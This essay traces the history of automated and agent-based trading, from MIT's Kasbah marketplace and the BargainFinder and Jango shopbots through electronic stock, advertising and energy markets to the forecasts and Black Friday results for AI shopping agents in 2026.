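To close a deal, an agent looked up the best price on the other side of the market and sent a binding offer, which the other agent could only accept or reject. If it accepted, Kasbah removed both agents and notified their owners of the deal, and the owners had to meet and exchange the goods for money.

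These fixed schedules were easy to exploit. If the seller in the example knew how buying agents worked, she could set both her first and lowest prices at 50 and wait. With no rival seller, the anxious buyer's agent would pay her 50 at 5 pm instead of 40 at 3 pm. Rasmusson and Janson complained in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets* (1999) that most research on agent markets avoided this problem by giving every agent a set strategy. In an open market, people would write agents to take advantage of the others.

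### A day of trading mugs and watches

The group first tested Kasbah on its own members, about ten students and a faculty member, who traded playing cards for play money. The testers were annoyed when agents did things no person would do, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. Chavez and Maes concluded that users wanted smarter agents that needed less detailed instructions. But Chavez (1997) reported in his thesis, *Kasbah*, that when he asked the same testers for improvements, they mostly wanted more market information so that they could set the prices themselves. He fixed the fault in how agents accepted offers but kept the agents simple.

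The larger trial took place on 30 October 1996, at a Media Lab symposium for people from industry. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, who described the trial in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, gave each of 171 participants three objects and 50 units of play money. The objects were of nine kinds, including mugs, watches, cameras and boxes of chocolates. Participants created agents at 20 kiosks during the breaks and received a pager message when an agent made a deal. At the end of the day they could buy a bottle of wine for 70 units.

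In six hours, participants created 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals. The 82 per cent success rate slightly overstates how well the system worked, because the organisers added their own agents just before the close to get rid of leftover goods.

The choice of strategy affected prices roughly as intended. Anxious buying agents paid about 45 on average for a mug, and frugal ones about 25. (Chavez writes at one point in his thesis that anxious agents paid less, but this looks like a slip, since he later concludes that frugal agents got better deals.) For most goods, though, frugal buyers were the most likely to make a deal, which one would not expect from the price curves alone. This was probably because participants kept intervening. Each changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average, so people still did much of the haggling by hand.

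The market also responded to news. When somebody spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch, the price of watches collapsed, then recovered once the organisers denied it.

The complaints were mostly practical. Some people had trouble with their pagers, and the desk where they exchanged goods was overcrowded. Several participants' agents spent more money than the participants had, in some cases because the participants had misunderstood how the agents negotiated and in others because they had counted on sales that never came. Chavez and colleagues relied on conversations and on what students saw at the kiosks, not on a formal survey. They reported that some participants skipped sessions to follow their agents' every move. This showed enthusiasm, but agents don't save their owners much time if they need constant watching.

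Guttman and colleagues later wrote that consumers preferred simple, predictable agents to ones that adapted to the market. The one-day trial is weak evidence for this preference because it offered only simple agents, but it does show that people with no training could use them.

### The same idea with real money

The trial left out much of what makes second-hand trade difficult. Everybody was in one building, and the goods came from a short list, so nobody had to describe what they were trading. If one party failed to turn up, the organisers used their own stock to complete the deal for the other.

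Smith (1998), in *Kasbah@MIT*, described a version without this help, which the group opened to everyone at MIT in February 1998 for trading used books and music with real money. Over the next few months, 719 people joined and created many agents, but they made so few deals that Smith called the numerical results inconclusive.

The software caused some of the trouble. With several hundred agents in the market, a deal could take several minutes to go through, and pages loaded slowly. Sellers had to fill in a separate form for every CD. To decide whether two descriptions referred to the same thing, the system compared their text and accepted any match above 66 per cent. This let a buyer who typed "George Orwel" find a copy of *1984*. This matching would not have worked for furniture or cars, where, as Chavez pointed out, no fixed form covers every feature a buyer might care about.

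But slow software was probably not the main reason for the lack of sales, since somebody selling a textbook over several weeks can wait a few minutes for a deal. Smith's explanation was that a marketplace needs many items that many people want, and this one didn't have them. B2B exchanges would soon have the same liquidity problem on a larger scale.

There was also little to gain from haggling over such cheap goods. One user's 29 active agents included one that was asking $4.09 for a Crowded House CD and would accept $4.00.

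### BargainFinder, Jango and the shops that blocked them

Comparison agents avoided the problem of an empty market by searching existing shops. Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder, which compared music CD prices, on 30 June 1995, according to Greenwald and Kephart's *Shopbots and Pricebots*. A shopper named an album, and the program requested its price from nine online shops.

A third of the shops blocked BargainFinder's requests. Guttman and colleagues explained that merchants did not want to compete on price alone, and that BargainFinder's users never saw the other services the merchants offered on their sites. About as many little-known shops asked to join. The incentives were the same as on the B2B exchanges, where established suppliers had regular customers to lose and newcomers did not.

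Jango, a later comparison agent, got around the blocking by sending its requests from each shopper's own browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers. Jango also reduced the work of adding shops. Andersen's programmers had to write instructions for each site by hand and rewrite them whenever the site changed its layout, while Jango could generate much of this from sample searches. The method worked on nearly half of the sites its developers picked at random.

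BargainFinder remained a limited demonstration. Jango had been built to search shops even if they objected, but by 1998 it belonged to the web portal Excite, which had its own commercial interests and decided which shops Jango searched. Excite's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Other comparison services kept growing. Greenwald and Kephart thought in 1999 that retailers were blocking such services less, although retailers have since resumed blocking, this time against AI agents. Amazon and Barnes & Noble tolerated price requests from the service DealPilot, reasoning that buyers also cared about a shop's name. Kephart and colleagues tried DealPilot on a Harry Potter book that the three biggest online booksellers were offering for $8.97 or $8.98. Within 20 seconds it listed about 50 combinations of shop and delivery option, the cheapest at $8.47.

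### When the sellers have agents too

If shoppers can compare prices in seconds, sellers have to react quickly too. The bookseller Books.com already had a program that checked prices at Amazon, Borders and Barnes & Noble whenever a customer looked at a book, then undercut the lowest, typically by 1 per cent of the retail price. The IBM researchers called such programs "pricebots" and asked what would happen if every seller had one.

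Kephart and colleagues simulated five sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to supply. A quarter of shoppers looked at one seller's price, a quarter compared two sellers, and half compared all five. To put their model in dollars, suppose there are 1,000 shoppers and the most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100.

If all five sellers charge $50, each gets 200 shoppers. Half of them buy, so each seller earns $5,000. A seller that cuts its price to $49 attracts 650 shoppers: 50 who check only that seller, 100 who compare two prices and 500 who compare them all. It earns about $16,200. (Kephart and colleagues gave the undercutter's share as 80 per cent, but their buyer mix and their other results imply 65.) The others then undercut it, and the price keeps falling to about $2, where the cheapest seller earns only $1,250. It could earn as much by charging $50 to the 50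 shoppers who check only that seller. Prices jump back to $50, undercutting becomes profitable again, and the cycle restarts.

In *Shopbot Economics* (1999), Kephart and Greenwald found that such price wars arise when sellers respond only to their rivals' current prices and some shoppers, but not all, look at only one price. Every seller could keep charging $50 if nobody compared prices, while competition would hold prices down near cost if everybody did.

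The cycles depend on sellers that know exactly how shoppers behave but never think ahead. Greenwald and Kephart also simulated sellers with learning programs, and found that these could settle into a different pattern, in which each seller varies its price unpredictably so that rivals cannot easily undercut it. In a simpler version of their model, each seller's expected profit per shopper is then

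*profit = share of shoppers who don't compare × (most a shopper will pay − cost) ÷ number of sellers*

If five sellers offer a product that costs them $10, and shoppers will pay up to $20, each seller makes a profit of 50 cents per shopper when a quarter of shoppers don't compare prices. If that share falls to a tenth, the profit falls to 20 cents. Sellers therefore have good reason to make comparison difficult, and the large music shops that blocked BargainFinder seem to have understood this.

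### Which jobs the software kept

*Agents and other 'Intelligent Software' for e-Commerce*, an overview from around the end of the 1990s, noted that agents mostly searched for products and prices and negotiated only in auctions. Both uses lasted. Price comparison sites became a normal part of shopping, and people still bid on eBay through automatic bidding, which Amazon offered on its auction site in 2000. The bidder enters a maximum, and the program raises the bid only when somebody else does. Sellers also kept using software to change their prices. In *IBM's Dynamic Pricing Helps Retailers Navigate Online Price Wars* (2016), Taft reported on repricing software that IBM was supplying to online retailers.

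Agents that bargained freely on a person's behalf did not catch on. Kasbah's rules were crude, but the one-day trial suggests that crude rules were good enough when there were many buyers and sellers and it was clear what was for sale. Better bargaining software would not have increased the number of textbooks available to the MIT students who wanted them. It might have helped describe complicated goods, and an open market would have needed agents that were harder to exploit.

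Access was a separate obstacle, and Jango showed that clever programming could overcome it well enough to read a shop's prices without the shop's consent. Negotiating required that consent, and most online shops posted a price that customers could take or leave. The MIT group's next system, Tete-a-Tete, was supposed to bargain over warranties, delivery times and returns as well as price, which answered the merchants' complaint that agents looked only at price. But each merchant still had to run its own sales agent, and a shop that could change its posted prices whenever it liked had little reason to run one.

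Bidding and repricing programs worked within existing ways of trading. Auction sites already had rules for accepting bids, and retailers could reprice their own stock without asking customers or competitors.

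## Markets in which automation did take over

In share trading and online advertising, software replaced most of the people who used to match buyers with sellers. If established firms, distrust and a lack of standards held back the industrial exchanges, the markets that automated presumably avoided those obstacles or found ways around them.

### Share trading

Suppose an investor uses her broker's app to buy 100 shares at the best available price. The broker's software checks that she can pay and chooses where to send the order. If it goes to an exchange, the exchange's computer matches it with the cheapest waiting offer and publishes the price. A clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, then becomes the seller to the investor and the buyer to whoever sold the shares, so neither side needs to know who the other is or whether the other can pay. The shares and the money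 change hands one business day later, compared with three in the 2000s.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated late. In 1975 Congress called for a national market linked by computers, but people on the NYSE's floor handled most trading in shares listed there until October 2006. By then, shares listed on the rival exchange Nasdaq had traded automatically for more than a decade. The NYSE then changed quickly, according to figures in the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

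| Trading in NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume traded on the NYSE itself | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Time the NYSE took to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The number of brokers with seats on the NYSE is better evidence that people lost their work than the fall in the exchange's share of volume, which shows only that orders moved to other venues. The number fell from 1,366 just before the NYSE became a public company to about 800 a few years later, according to Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800*. Specialists, the floor dealers who managed trading in particular shares, took part in one trade in 30, down from one in seven five years earlier.

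Floor traders had resisted electronic trading for years, according to Euromoney's *Exchange trading*, and an SEC rule had helped them. If the NYSE displayed an offer at $20.00, an electronic rival could not fill an order at $20.01, even if someone on the floor took ten seconds to respond. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, removed this protection from quotes that could not be filled automatically, so the NYSE had to automate or let other markets ignore its prices.

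Rising trading volume also made the old system hard to keep. Labovitz, who worked on the NYSE's switch to electronic trading, recalled that management saw no way for clerks to type 20 strokes a second. By 2009 investors and dealers were making more than 900 trades a second in NYSE-listed shares. Floor traders had also lost influence when the exchange became a public company, because its new shareholders wanted to win back business.

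Established traders could delay automation in the stock market too, but a regulator had the power to overrule them, whereas no regulator could require valve makers to post their prices on an exchange.

Electronic stock exchanges also attracted trade cheaply. Many paid a small rebate to traders whose offers were waiting on the list, and charged the traders who accepted them. The SEC capped the charge at 0.3 cents a share, or 0.015 per cent of a $20 share, whereas industrial exchanges had tried to charge 2 to 5 per cent. The rebates helped create a new kind of professional trader whose computers posted offers all day, so an investor could nearly always find a match. By 2009 high-frequency traders, whose programs traded within milliseconds, made about half of all trades in American shares, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*.

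### Online advertising

When somebody opens a news page, the publisher can auction the advertising space while the page loads. The publisher's selling software, called a supply-side platform, sends a bid request describing the space, the page, the device and any available information about the reader. Advertisers' buying software, called demand-side platforms, compares the request with the advertisers' instructions and returns bids. The supply-side platform picks a winner and notifies it, and the advertisement appears. The bidding takes tens of milliseconds.

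Salespeople could not sell advertising one view at a time. At $4 per thousand views, one view costs 0.4 cents, which a salesperson on $30 an hour earns in about half a second. They therefore sold views in bulk, at one price for many different readers. Software made it possible to price each view separately.

Three buying platforms and three selling platforms started work on the common message format, OpenRTB, in November 2010. According to IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), they began with a small problem, the lists of advertisements publishers wanted to block, and had a standard for it within a month. By June 2011 the format covered auctions for display, video and mobile advertising, and in January 2012 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body, adopted it. The X12 committee and RosettaNet had needed far longer to get firms connected.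 One likely reason is that all six founders of OpenRTB were in business to trade automatically, so they had no older system to protect.

Automated buying made up 4 per cent of the display advertising market in November 2010, according to the IAB (2016). Excluding search advertising, American advertisers spent $162.4 billion on automated purchases and $18 billion on other placements in 2025, according to IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026). The automated share was thus 90 per cent, and it was already 89 per cent in 2021. The 2010 figure covers a narrower market, but the change was clearly large and took at most eleven years.

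Much less of this money goes through open auctions, because the IAB and PwC also count an advertisement as automated if it is ordered through a single publisher's own system, such as a social network's. Social media took in $117.7 billion in 2025. If advertisers bought nearly all of that through the networks' own systems, about $45 billion was left for every other kind of automated sale. Ten companies collected 84.1 per cent of all internet advertising revenue, including search. Advertising thus became almost entirely electronic, but much of the trade stayed in systems that were each controlled by one seller, much as happened with EDI and private networks.

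No one guaranteed payment either. The selling platform typically pays the publisher before collecting from the buying platform, but its contract usually lets it take the money back if the buying platform fails. Axios (2023) reported that MediaMath, a buying platform that had helped found OpenRTB, filed for bankruptcy in 2023 owing other platforms more than $100 million. Two of the largest creditors, Magnite and PubMatic, moved to recover their losses from publishers, according to AdExchanger's *Publishers Cry Foul As SSPs Claw Back Revenue Lost To MediaMath's Bankruptcy*. Google, Index Exchange and others said they would pay publishers anyway.

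The publishers were angry but kept selling. MediaMath's debts were less than 0.1 per cent of that year's automated advertising revenue, and none of the publishers AdExchanger interviewed had relied on the company for much income. An advertiser also loses less than a cent when it pays for a worthless view, far less than a pump maker loses on a bad batch of valves.

Advertising also grew despite good reasons to distrust the largest operator. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for advertising exchanges and for the software publishers use to manage their ad space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) described dozens of Google policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in its favour. One, called "Last Look", let Google's exchange bid after seeing the best rival offer. In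 September 2026 the judge banned that practice and ordered Google to share bid data with rival software, but did not make it sell the exchange, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. Publishers presumably accepted Google's rules because they needed its advertisers, whereas industrial suppliers who distrusted an exchange could keep selling to their regular customers.

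### EnronOnline

The energy company Enron opened a trading website for natural gas and electricity in October 1999. By the end of 2000, the site had carried 548,000 transactions with a face value of $336 billion, according to Enron's annual report. The average transaction was about $610,000.

EnronOnline avoided the problem of starting with no trade because Enron was the buyer or seller in every deal. Enron might offer to buy gas at $2.98 a unit and sell it at $3.02, and a visitor could accept either price without waiting for another visitor. Enron was also already a large energy trader and moved its existing business onto the site. By November 2000 the site handled 85 per cent of Enron's North American gas transactions and half of its electricity transactions, according to the company's *Wholesale Operations 2000 Goals*.

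The $336 billion overstates how much energy was bought for use, since traders could sell the same gas many times. Some of the trade was also artificial. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, staff of FERC, the American energy regulator, concluded that the site had made it easier for traders to carry out wash trades, offsetting deals that create an appearance of activity. They estimated that Enron, which could see everyone's trades on the site while its customers saw only posted prices, made more than $500 million from speculation there in 2000 and 2001.

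A customer who agreed to buy next winter's gas from Enron depended on Enron still being in business then. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the regulator's staff judged in August 2001, with little support, that the chance of Enron failing was remote. On 28 November, a rating agency downgraded Enron's debt to junk. *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001) reported that day that one trading partner said the downgrade cancelled its agreements with Enron, and that EnronOnline had reportedly stopped trading. IT World Canada reported that trading resumed the next day, but customers were already leaving. After Enron went bankrupt in December, the site could only post prices, according to Energy Risk's *Setting a new pace*.

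Customers left Enron but kept trading online. IntercontinentalExchange, a rival site where many firms traded with each other, reported in the week of the downgrade that its volume had risen 65 per cent in a month. Its head, Jeffrey Sprecher, later told a Senate committee that in March 2002 it had begun offering contracts with a clearing house as the counterparty. Traders who chose these contracts no longer had to rely on the credit of whoever had taken the other side.

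### Travel, shopping and office supplies

Airline tickets were easy to automate because a flight number, a date and a fare describe most of what a passenger is buying. The Airlines Reporting Corporation, which the airlines own, collects money from American travel agents and passes it on. American Airlines could profit from listing its rivals' flights because they paid it for each booking. Online agents later took over much of the work of high-street agents. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com, reported about $166 billion of travel bookings in 2024.

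Consumer marketplaces wrote their own rules and gradually took charge of payment. eBay started with little more than ratings, while the Chinese company Alibaba launched an escrow service in 2004. Sales on eBay were about $75 billion in 2024. Amazon already had customers when it let other firms sell alongside it. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, told shareholders that these firms' share of the goods sold on Amazon rose from 3 per cent in 1999 to 58 per cent in 2018.

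Amazon has since done something similar for firms. It told shareholders in 2023 that Amazon Business was selling about $35 billion of goods a year. The Census Bureau's figures imply a smaller total, roughly $15 billion, for all American B2B marketplaces in 2022, probably because Amazon's figure is worldwide and the Bureau classes Amazon as a retailer. Even $35 billion is only 2.4 per cent of the marketplace trade that Forrester forecast for the US in 2004. Amazon Business is strongest in indirect goods, such as office and cleaning supplies, whose late delivery rarely stops a factory.

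### Six features compared

The table compares these markets with the industrial exchanges that failed. Many of the entries are judgements.

| Market | Standard product | Guaranteed settlement | Rule-maker | Fragmented sellers | Many small trades | Incumbents able to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Yes | Yes | SEC | Yes | Yes | Banks yes, floor traders no |
| Online advertising | Only the description | No | IAB and Google | Yes | Yes | Large platforms yes |
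| Air travel | Yes | Yes | Regulator and airlines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer marketplaces | Partly | Mostly | The marketplace | Yes | Yes | Some |
| EnronOnline | Yes | Only while Enron was solvent | Enron | No | No, large ones | Yes |
| Failed industrial exchanges | Sometimes | Rarely | Weak | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |

The number of competing sellers explains little about which markets automated. Air travel automated without a large number of small sellers, and many exchanges that had them failed. Chemdex, for example, had plenty of suppliers and still closed. Guaranteed settlement helped automated trading in shares and energy, but automated advertising sales grew without it.

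Every successful market had a strong rule-maker, but this doesn't show that it was the most important feature, because a rule-maker's power can partly result from the market's success. eBay and Enron wrote rules only for their own sites, which Chemdex could also do. eBay had more power because traders wanted to stay there whatever the rules were. The column for small trades has a similar problem, since automation can itself lead to smaller trades. The average trade in NYSE-listed shares shrank by almost two-thirds as trading became automatic, and advertisers began buying single views only when software made it possible.

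It is also too easy to find features that fit the outcomes once they are known. Suppose a feature has no effect on automation and is as likely as not to be present in any market. The chance that all five successes have it and the failed exchanges lack it is 1 in 64. An analyst who tried 45 such features would have about an even chance of finding at least one perfect fit. The size of the loss from one bad trade, which is not in the table, separates advertising from valves better than most of the features listed there.

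Natural gas is a fairer comparison, because firms were trading it online during the same years, and through the same stock-market crash, in which the exchanges for industrial parts failed. A 2001 estimate quoted by the Senate committee put online trading at 38 per cent of the natural gas marketed in the United States. Enron's role as a dealer cannot fully explain this, since Altra and IntercontinentalExchange, which matched other firms' trades, also attracted business. Gas is the same whoever sells it, and a buyer can replace a missing delivery from another supplier, though perhaps at a higher price. This supports Malone and colleagues' argument that standard products mattered, but gas traders also had experienced brokers and an established futures market, which most buyers of industrial parts lacked.

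## Forecasts of buying by AI agents, and the first results

An agent built on a current language model can read an ordinary shop's website, choose a product, enter the address and card number, and place the order. Meta introduced a free agent called Muse in September 2026. The weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November, was the first large test of whether shoppers would use agents to pay. Very few did, although forecasters had attributed as much as a fifth of that week's online spending to AI.

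Most of that gap comes from definitions. An agent purchase is one that an AI agent completes itself, not one it only advised on. Forecasts of "AI-driven" sales usually cover much more than these purchases.

### What the forecasters counted

The research firm eMarketer, which stood out for its caution in 2000, put AI-driven commerce at roughly 3 per cent of American online sales in 2026 and 15 per cent by 2030 in *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey had published a much larger figure in *The agentic commerce opportunity* (2025), and Gartner included a forecast for business buying in its annual predictions in October 2025.

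The press reported other forecasts. MediaPost's *Agentic Commerce Forecast To Reach 1.3B Users By 2031* (2026) covered one from Juniper Research, and its *AI Agents Forecast To Drive $100B In Sales By Next Year* (2026) covered another that autumn. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reported a projection by the software company Salesforce for the week of Black Friday. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, reported a forecast that Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing arm, gave at a conference a week after Cyber Monday.

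| Forecaster | Target date | Forecast | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Cyber Week 2026 | $75.8 billion of $357 billion worldwide | Spending that AI "drives" |
| eMarketer | 2026 | Under $50 billion, about 3% of US online sales | AI-driven commerce |
| eMarketer | 2030 | Nearly $300 billion, about 15% | AI-driven commerce |
| Reported by MediaPost | 2027 | $100 billion | Sales that AI agents "drive" |
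| Oteh | Around Cyber Monday 2027 | About 10% | Purchases by agents |
| Gartner | 2028 | 90% of B2B buying, over $15 trillion | Buying that agents "intermediate" |
| McKinsey | 2030 | Up to $1 trillion in the US, $3–5 trillion worldwide | Consumer sales that agents "orchestrate" |
| Juniper | 2031 | 1.3 billion | Users |

Only Oteh's forecast is clearly about purchases made by agents. The others use verbs that could mean anything from suggesting a product to completing an order.

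Forecasts differ as widely as they did in 2000. eMarketer's figures for 2030 imply total American online sales of about $2 trillion, so McKinsey's upper figure would be half of that total. McKinsey's forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because McKinsey wrote "up to".

Gartner's two numbers for business buying are hard to reconcile. If $15 trillion were 90 per cent of all B2B spending, the total would be less than $17 trillion, but Gartner had earlier put world trade between firms at $105 trillion for 2004. The 90 per cent must therefore be a share of something narrower than all trade, or be measured by something other than value. Gartner expected the money to flow through "AI agent exchanges", a phrase that would also have fitted its forecasts of 2000.

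### A ladder of measures

AI can take part in a purchase to four different degrees, and published figures exist for most of them.

| Step | What happens | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | A shopper clicks through from an AI assistant, or an agent opens a shop's page | Under 1% of retailers' web traffic |
| Recommendation | AI helps a person choose, and the person buys | More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose |
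| Approved purchase | The agent fills the basket and a person confirms the order | Under 0.5% of transactions, together with the next step |
| Purchase by the agent alone | The agent pays within limits set in advance | 9% of consumers are open to it |

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported the traffic figure, which comes from the consultancy Bain. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gave the figure for recommendations. Visits can be less common than recommendations because a shopper who asks a chatbot which television to buy may then go straight to a shop she already uses.

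Growth rates for visits get the most attention but are the least informative. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that AI traffic on one company's shopping platform quadrupled in a month. Adobe found that AI traffic to American retailers was up 91 per cent on 2025 and 1,373 per cent on 2024, so it grew almost eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second. According to the security company HUMAN, 84 per cent of requests from Muse were for product and search pages, so even the agents were mostly browsing.

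### Black Friday weekend

The payments company Adyen found that agents made less than 0.5 per cent of the transactions it processed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Accertify, which screens orders for fraud, found that agents placed orders at 55 per cent of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample but made well under 1 per cent of purchases.

Accertify's two results are easy to reconcile. If agents place one order in every thousand, a shop that takes 800 orders has a 55 per cent chance of receiving at least one from an agent. Many shops can therefore have received an order from an agent even though agents place only a small share of all orders.

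Other figures were lower still. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders over the weekend. That is about 0.05 per cent of the $40 billion in payments Stripe processed over the same weekend a year earlier. Manic's figure was one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent.

These companies serve different shops, and each can count only the agents it recognises. An agent that fills in a shop's own forms can look like a person, so some counts are probably too low. But agents' share would have to be six times Adyen's upper limit to reach the 3 per cent that eMarketer attributes to AI-driven commerce, and more than 40 times to reach Salesforce's 21 per cent. Undercounting is unlikely to explain gaps of that size, so most AI-driven sales must be purchases that people completed themselves.

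Even the size of a typical agent order is in dispute. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers shops that use the company's fraud-prevention service, put the average at $218, more than twice the $98 average for direct purchases. But 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the technology site The Next Web, put agents' share at 0.4 per cent of the world's online transactions and 0.2 per cent of their value. That would make the average agent order half the size of the average online order.

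The growth figures differ too. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, said agents were selling 3.3 times more than on the previous Black Friday (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). Shopify may have included sales that AI only referred, which were already much more common than agent orders in 2025. Agent orders could also have grown 197-fold and still be a tiny share of the total. If agents had placed one order in 100,000 in 2025, they would now place about one in 600, after allowing for the 19 per cent growth in Forter's total volume.

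A founder of Evertune, a company that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Stripe's head of economic research replied that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that people who tried it seemed to come back. He has a point, since Muse did not exist in August and accounted for 53 per cent of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday. Online shopping also started small, and the first forecasts of it were too low.

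### Retailers that block agents

Established shops have responded to AI agents much as they did to BargainFinder in 1995. Amazon asked Meta to remove its site from Muse, then blocked the agent in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents. Muse's users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use", and they also had trouble on other sites, including Delta Air Lines, Yelp and eBay (Mousicos, 2026, *Agentic AI*).

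Amazon has also sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Like Jango in the 1990s, Comet sends its requests from the shopper's own browser. A retailer that wins such a case could use the law to block agents that work this way, even where it cannot block them with software.

Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out, because it is building its own. The consultancy Kearney credited Amazon's shopping assistant with $12 billion of extra sales in 2025, about 2 per cent of its business. An outside agent might show other shops first to a shopper who would have gone directly to Amazon. Meta hopes to cover the cost of running Muse by charging fees on the purchases Muse makes. These fees resemble the industrial exchanges' commission and give shops the same reason to prefer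 customers who come to them directly.

Testers at Human Forward tried 200 websites and found that, like Amazon, about half of the large retailers and popular brands would not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) described several other policies. The shopping channel QVC lets agents buy. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but does not let agents use its own checkout. A shopper can pick a Walmart product inside Google's assistant, Gemini, but Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, then takes over the basket.

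Blocking by one company matters more in online retail than it did in industrial trade, because so many shoppers end up at Amazon. About 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7 per cent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's site. But PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reported that 45 per cent of people who shop with AI had bought from a retailer they had never tried before. AI seems better at introducing shoppers to unfamiliar sellers than the exchanges were at introducing industrial buyers to them, perhaps because faulty goods from a new supplier could halt a factory.

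### Mistakes, fraud and liability

In autumn 2026 the card company Visa had 22 AI models from 12 laboratories each attempt 15 shopping tasks, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The models failed in 43 per cent of the runs, often because they misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to suit video games. In 54 per cent of the failures, or about 23 per cent of all runs, the agent decided to buy something anyway.

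Visa's test involved no real payments, and Visa sells services meant to make agents safer, so it benefits if people worry about agents. Still, the tasks were ordinary. A shopper who looks at the basket before paying can catch many such mistakes in a few seconds, and it is reasonable to want that check.

In a survey for Visa, 54 per cent of American adults had used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle a transaction. PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) described surveys of 5,241 consumers and 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The consumers were willing to let agents search and compare, but wanted to approve purchases and have a clear way to reverse them.

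Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries in January 2026. Of these, 74 per cent said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but only 9 per cent were open to fully autonomous shopping. The first figure shows little, since few people have their best friend make purchases for them. The second is more useful, but the survey took place eight months before Muse appeared, and people often change their minds about a product once they can try it.

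It is also unclear who pays for a mistake. According to 凤凰网, the electronics chain Best Buy says in its terms that it is not responsible for agents' errors. American Express plans to protect customers against wrong charges, but only on eligible purchases by registered agents. JPMorgan forbids outside agents from operating its customers' accounts. If an agent orders the wrong laptop from Best Buy, who pays could therefore depend on the shopper's card and agent. Merchants in the PYMNTS survey also wanted clear liability rules, as well as protection against fraud and against agents that steer shoppers to competitors.

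Fraudsters can also set up shops to attract agents. The marketing chief of the chip designer Arm said she had read that 4,000 new shopping websites appeared in the first eight days of November, and that one in five was a scam. An agent that compares fifty shops for the lowest price is more likely to come across a scam site than a person who checks three familiar shops.

### Competing checkout standards

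Several companies have written protocols, or shared rules for messages, so that agents do not have to click through web pages. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed with Stripe, lets a shop give ChatGPT direct access to its checkout. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol works similarly for Google's agents. Like Ariba and Commerce One in 2000, OpenAI and Google each want to keep their customers, and a shop that wants orders from both has to support both protocols.

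Other protocols handle separate steps. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare supports, let an agent prove its identity with each request, so a shop can tell it from a fraudster's program. These can work alongside either checkout protocol. In November OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits the customer has set.

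In early September 2026, 85 per cent of agent orders on Forter's network went through checkout protocols. By the week of Black Friday the share had fallen to 20 per cent, nearly all of it from ChatGPT and about 2 percentage points from Google. Total agent orders on the network rose sixteenfold over roughly the same period, which implies that protocol orders grew nearly fourfold. Orders from Muse and xAI's Grok, which fill in a shop's ordinary web pages as a person would, grew far faster.

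Unlike the programs of 2000, AI agents can work without an agreed format, at least for consumer goods. But an agent using a shop's ordinary pages looks like the automated fraud that shops already block, so the identity protocols may matter more than the checkout protocols.

### Experiments with agents on both sides

New problems appear when a shopper's agent deals with a seller's agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with agents for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent received a request, searched for businesses, messaged their agents and paid for an offer. The agents ran on models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

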